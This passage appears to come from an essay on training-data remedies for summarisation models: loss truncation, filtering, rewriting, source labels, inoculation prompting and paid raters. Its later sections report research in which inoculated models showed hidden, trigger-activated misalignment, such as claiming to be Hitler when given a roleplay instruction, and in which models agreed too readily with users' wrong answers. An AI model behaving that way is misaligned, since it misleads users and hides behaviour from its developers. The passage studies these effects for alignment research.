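Training on the filtered data gave nearly as good a ROUGE-2 score as training on the full set, and better scores on the other measures. But the program that computed the support score also chose the training data, and nobody read the summaries to confirm the improvement. On CNN/Daily Mail, where the references had fewer unsupported details to begin with, the informativeness score and one of the three support scores got slightly worse.

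### Ignoring the examples a model finds least likely

In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) built a filter that needs no separate checker. They read 300 Gigaword headlines and found that 35% included facts that weren't in the accompanying passage. One headline said that a Microsoft upgrade would be available on Thursday, but the passage didn't mention a day. Such headlines were harder for a language model to predict, with an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others.

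Loss truncation uses this difference. The model first trains on every example, because early losses are uninformative, and then skips any example whose loss is in the top fraction $c$ of recent examples. Kang and Hashimoto set $c$ to 0.6 for the headlines. If 35% of headlines need outside facts, skipping 60% must also remove more than a third of the headlines that don't.

To generate each headline, the researchers had the model write many candidates, then picked one at random from the tenth it considered most likely. Crowdworkers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. These headlines averaged 3.79, compared with 3.63 for human headlines and 3.51 for an ordinary model using beam search. The researchers didn't report a rating for loss truncation without the selection step, so some of the gain may come from selection. The selection step also made the headlines much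 less varied, lowering loss truncation's diversity score from 0.88 to 0.12, compared with 0.98 for ordinary sampling.

Loss truncation works better on details that vary from one example to the next than on habits many writers share. A model can't guess "Thursday", so that headline has a high loss. But thousands of Reddit users end a TL;DR by asking what to do, so the question is easy to predict. Loss truncation would tend to keep those summaries and might drop an unusual but accurate one.

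### What else a filter removes

Filters can discard good writing along with the faults. One of the references that Guo and colleagues class as inconsistent says 30 jobs are at risk at two First Milk creameries, in Pembrokeshire and the Lake District. The article reports 10 job losses in Haverfordwest and 20 in Cumbria. The article doesn't name the company, but the reference's total is correct and Haverfordwest is in Pembrokeshire. A model trained without such references has fewer examples of adding up figures or using general knowledge.

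A filter may also make a model more accurate simply by making it copy more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Faithful or Extractive?* by dividing the Gigaword training data into quarters by how many of a headline's words came from the passage. They trained a model on each quarter and had crowdworkers judge the results for 200 articles.

| Model | Words taken from the passage | Judged faithful |
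|---|---|---|
| Quarter that copies least | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Quarter that copies most | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All data | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| All data, loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |

Loss truncation made the model more faithful but also made it copy more. A straight line between the two nearest quarters suggests that a model copying this much would be faithful about 87.8% of the time even without loss truncation, so the extra copying could account for the whole gain.

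But headlines can copy less and still be accurate. Ladhak and colleagues also had each of the four quarter models write a headline, then used a trained checker to pick the one that copied least among those it classified as faithful. The chosen headlines took 64.6% of their words from the passage and were faithful 84.2% of the time, slightly more often than those from the model trained on all the data.

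Checking for support also doesn't catch omissions, and could make them more common. The cruise-ship bullets would pass, since everything in them is in the article. Suppose 40% of highlights leave out the main fact, and a filter rejects 10% of these but 30% of the fuller ones, because they contain more details to check. The share of highlights that leave out the main fact would then rise from 40% to 46%.

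Developers can also filter out text that shows signs of a particular habit, as LIMA did with first-person forum answers, but they first have to guess which words reveal the habit.

### Rewriting

A model can edit an author's text or write a new version from the same input. Rewording the cruise-ship bullets would still leave out the passenger's death, but a new summary of the article could include it. Huang, Yan and colleagues had a model write new summaries of news articles. Šakota and colleagues did the same for Wikipedia edits, and training on the new summaries worked better than training on the editors' own. But a model can't recover what only the author knew, such as the reason for an edit.

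Some models can write summaries that people rate as highly as human ones, but the choice of model matters. In *References Matter* (2025), three master's students rated nine summaries of each of 48 documents without knowing who or what had written them. They named Claude 3.5's summary the best 17% of the time, compared with 9% for the average human summary. They named a small Llama model's summary the worst 20% of the time, twice the human average.

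The summaries by different models were also more alike than those by different people. If a developer replaces thousands of authors with one model, the new training data may contain fewer human habits but repeat the model's own throughout. Rewriting can also make models more misaligned, as GPT-4o mini's versions of Vetter and colleagues' web pages did.

### Labelling the source

Developers can keep found text unchanged and tell the model where it came from. With a source label $s$, the best prediction becomes

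$$p(y \mid x, s) = \sum_{c}\sum_{g} p(y \mid x, c, g)\; p(c, g \mid x, s)$$

where $c$ is the assumed context and $g$ the author's purpose, as before. Suppose half the summaries in a dataset are news highlights, 40% of which omit the main fact, and the other half are commissioned summaries, 5% of which omit it. A model trained without labels would learn to omit the fact 22.5% of the time. A model trained with labels could learn both rates, and a developer could then ask for a commissioned summary and get the lower one.

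Labeling training text by source only works if the labels separate different purposes. Putting "CNN" on every CNN highlight wouldn't help a model trained only on those highlights, because the model would have no other style to switch to. A single label for Reddit would cover jokes, arguments and requests for advice.

*CTRL* (2019) and *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) are early examples of training a model to write differently after particular labels. A label can give the text's source or rate its quality, but someone has to supply the quality ratings. Metadata conditioning puts information that developers often already have, such as a page's web address, before the text during pretraining.

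### Naming the unwanted habit

In inoculation prompting, a developer labels the training prompts with a request for the habit they want to avoid, then leaves the request out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues developed the method independently of Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, and both groups published it in October 2025 under the title *Inoculation Prompting*.

In a simple test, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts. Without that instruction, the trained model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals. It had learned to attribute the Spanish to the instruction.

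The loss helps explain why this can work. Treat the language as a single choice, and let $m = \sigma(z)$ be the probability of Spanish, where $z$ is the model's internal score for it. When the target is in Spanish, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{d}{dz}(-\log m) = -(1-m)$$

so training pushes the score up with a force of $1-m$. If the model would use Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises this to 95%, the push is only 0.05. The model is already doing what the target shows, so training has little reason to make Spanish a general habit.

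This explanation predicts that a prompt will work better if it makes the untrained model show the habit more strongly. Wichers and colleagues found this relationship in four of five tests, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. A similar attempt with Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

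### A test on Reddit replies

Wichers and colleagues also tried the method on found text. They took about 24,000 replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, and chose replies that were both persuasive and abusive. They wanted a model to learn the persuasion without the abuse, so they added requests such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post".

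Four of the five requests tried in training made the model less abusive than one trained normally and told to be respectful only during testing. Those four also made the replies slightly more persuasive. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API", didn't work, perhaps because it describes the abuse only indirectly. A developer could try the same approach on TL;DRs by asking during training for a summary that ends with a plea for advice.

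In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) repeated the Reddit test and six others. Irrelevant prompts also made the model less abusive, though on average by less than the inoculation prompts did. A model can associate everything it learns with any sentence that appears throughout its training, such as a fact about Venus. When that sentence is missing, all the learned habits may weaken, including the wanted ones.

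They also couldn't reproduce the gain in persuasion. Their untrained model was already about four times as persuasive as the one Wichers and colleagues reported, and training on the Reddit replies made it less persuasive. Each of their results comes from a single training run, so small differences between prompts don't mean much.

Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt sometimes restored the wanted habit, but often brought back the unwanted one too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* therefore argues against adding the prompt to every example, because then no example shows the wanted habit without the prompt.

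### When inoculation fails

A developer has to know about the habit beforehand, and the model has to be able to produce it on request. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that prompts worked poorly against hate speech, which the model refused to write, and against a cipher it didn't yet know. They instead trained a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted behaviour, attached them during the main training, and removed them afterwards. This worked in both cases, and across nine tests it gave the best average trade-offs between keeping wanted behaviour and suppressing unwanted behaviour, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure of an improvement.

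Suppressing a habit also doesn't teach a model what to do instead. Wichers and colleagues used inoculation prompting to reduce a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers in mathematics, although changing "Behave" to "Respond" in one prompt made the method much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected the user in a stricter version of that test.

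The suppressed habit can also return. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that includes 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when a question used the same format as those 90 examples. They then added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. After training, most of the resulting models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time the prompt included that instruction, and almost never when it didn't. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the claim back. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only very similar wording set off the behaviour.

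Made-up labels have the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented quarantine token in the training prompts for harmful examples. Later prompts that mentioned quarantine without the token still made the model more misaligned.

Training a model on its own writing reduces the misalignment that returns with an inoculation prompt, but doesn't remove it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 with an inoculation prompt on deliberately wrong trivia answers. When they restored the prompt, 11.6% of the model's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had written the trivia answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. Found text comes from someone else, so developers can use this precaution only if the model rewrites the text first. Gautam and Shah (2026) report in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation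 Prompting* that a further, inexpensive stage of training also reduces the returning misalignment.

For a summariser, the trigger could be an ordinary request. A model inoculated against Reddit-style pleading might start to plead again when asked to summarise a Reddit post.

### Paying for text and judgments

Commissioning data lets developers specify the task, but their instructions also give the text a purpose. *References Matter* compares three collections of commissioned summaries. One required summaries that could stand in for the document. Another allowed only 75 characters and accepted a list of keywords. Both count as summarisation, but models trained on them would learn different tasks.

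Detailed instructions may also make writers more alike. The summaries meant to replace a document resembled one another more than those in the other two collections did, and the researchers suspect the stricter guidelines were the reason. Even so, human summaries of the same document differed greatly in all three collections, with an average ROUGE-L below 30 out of 100 when each was scored against the others. A single commissioned reference is therefore only one reasonable answer, and a model trained to match it also learns some of its writer's preferences.

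Paid raters have their own reasons for choosing one text over another. They may want to finish quickly or avoid having their work rejected, and some choices are easier than others. OpenAI's labellers, for example, tended to favour longer summaries. Wichers and colleagues also warn that training on human approval can teach a model to agree too readily with users.

Preference training can magnify even a slight bias of this kind. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and raters choose a long answer over an equally good short one 55% of the time. With the formula used earlier for headlines and $\beta = 0.1$, the share of long answers would rise to

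$$\frac{(0.55/0.45)^{10}}{1 + (0.55/0.45)^{10}} \approx 88\%$$

Developers can tell raters to ignore length, compare only answers of similar length, or correct for length statistically. They have to notice the bias first, just as they would have to notice a habit in found text.

Paying people to write answers can also remove useful challenges to a question's assumptions. In Xu and colleagues' sample, some Reddit users made such challenges, but OpenAI's commissioned writers never did, perhaps because they were paid to answer the questions.

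### What developers need to know first

The table compares the remedies by how much a developer must know about the authors' purposes before training. It lists source labels and inoculation prompts separately because they require different knowledge.

| Remedy | What developers must know about the purpose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Little, if checking for unsupported text. For other habits, the wording that reveals them | Loses sound examples and can leave omissions in place |
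| Rewriting | Little, if a model writes new text from the input. For edits, which parts served the author's purpose | Loses the author's knowledge and adds the model's habits |
| Source labels | Which sources were written for different purposes | The habit remains available under its label |
| Inoculation prompts | The unwanted habit, described so that the model can produce it | Can weaken wanted habits, and the unwanted one may return |
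| Elicited text and judgments | Little about the original authors, but a clear idea of the intended task | Expensive, and adds the aims of raters and those who instruct them |

A dataset audit can supply some of this knowledge, but even experts can miss a harmful pattern, as they often did in Ye and colleagues' experiment. Developers can't write an inoculation prompt or a list of revealing words for habits that nobody has spotted. They have a better chance of avoiding those habits if they use new text written from the input or comparisons by people who know the intended task, provided that they also check the new data for other habits.
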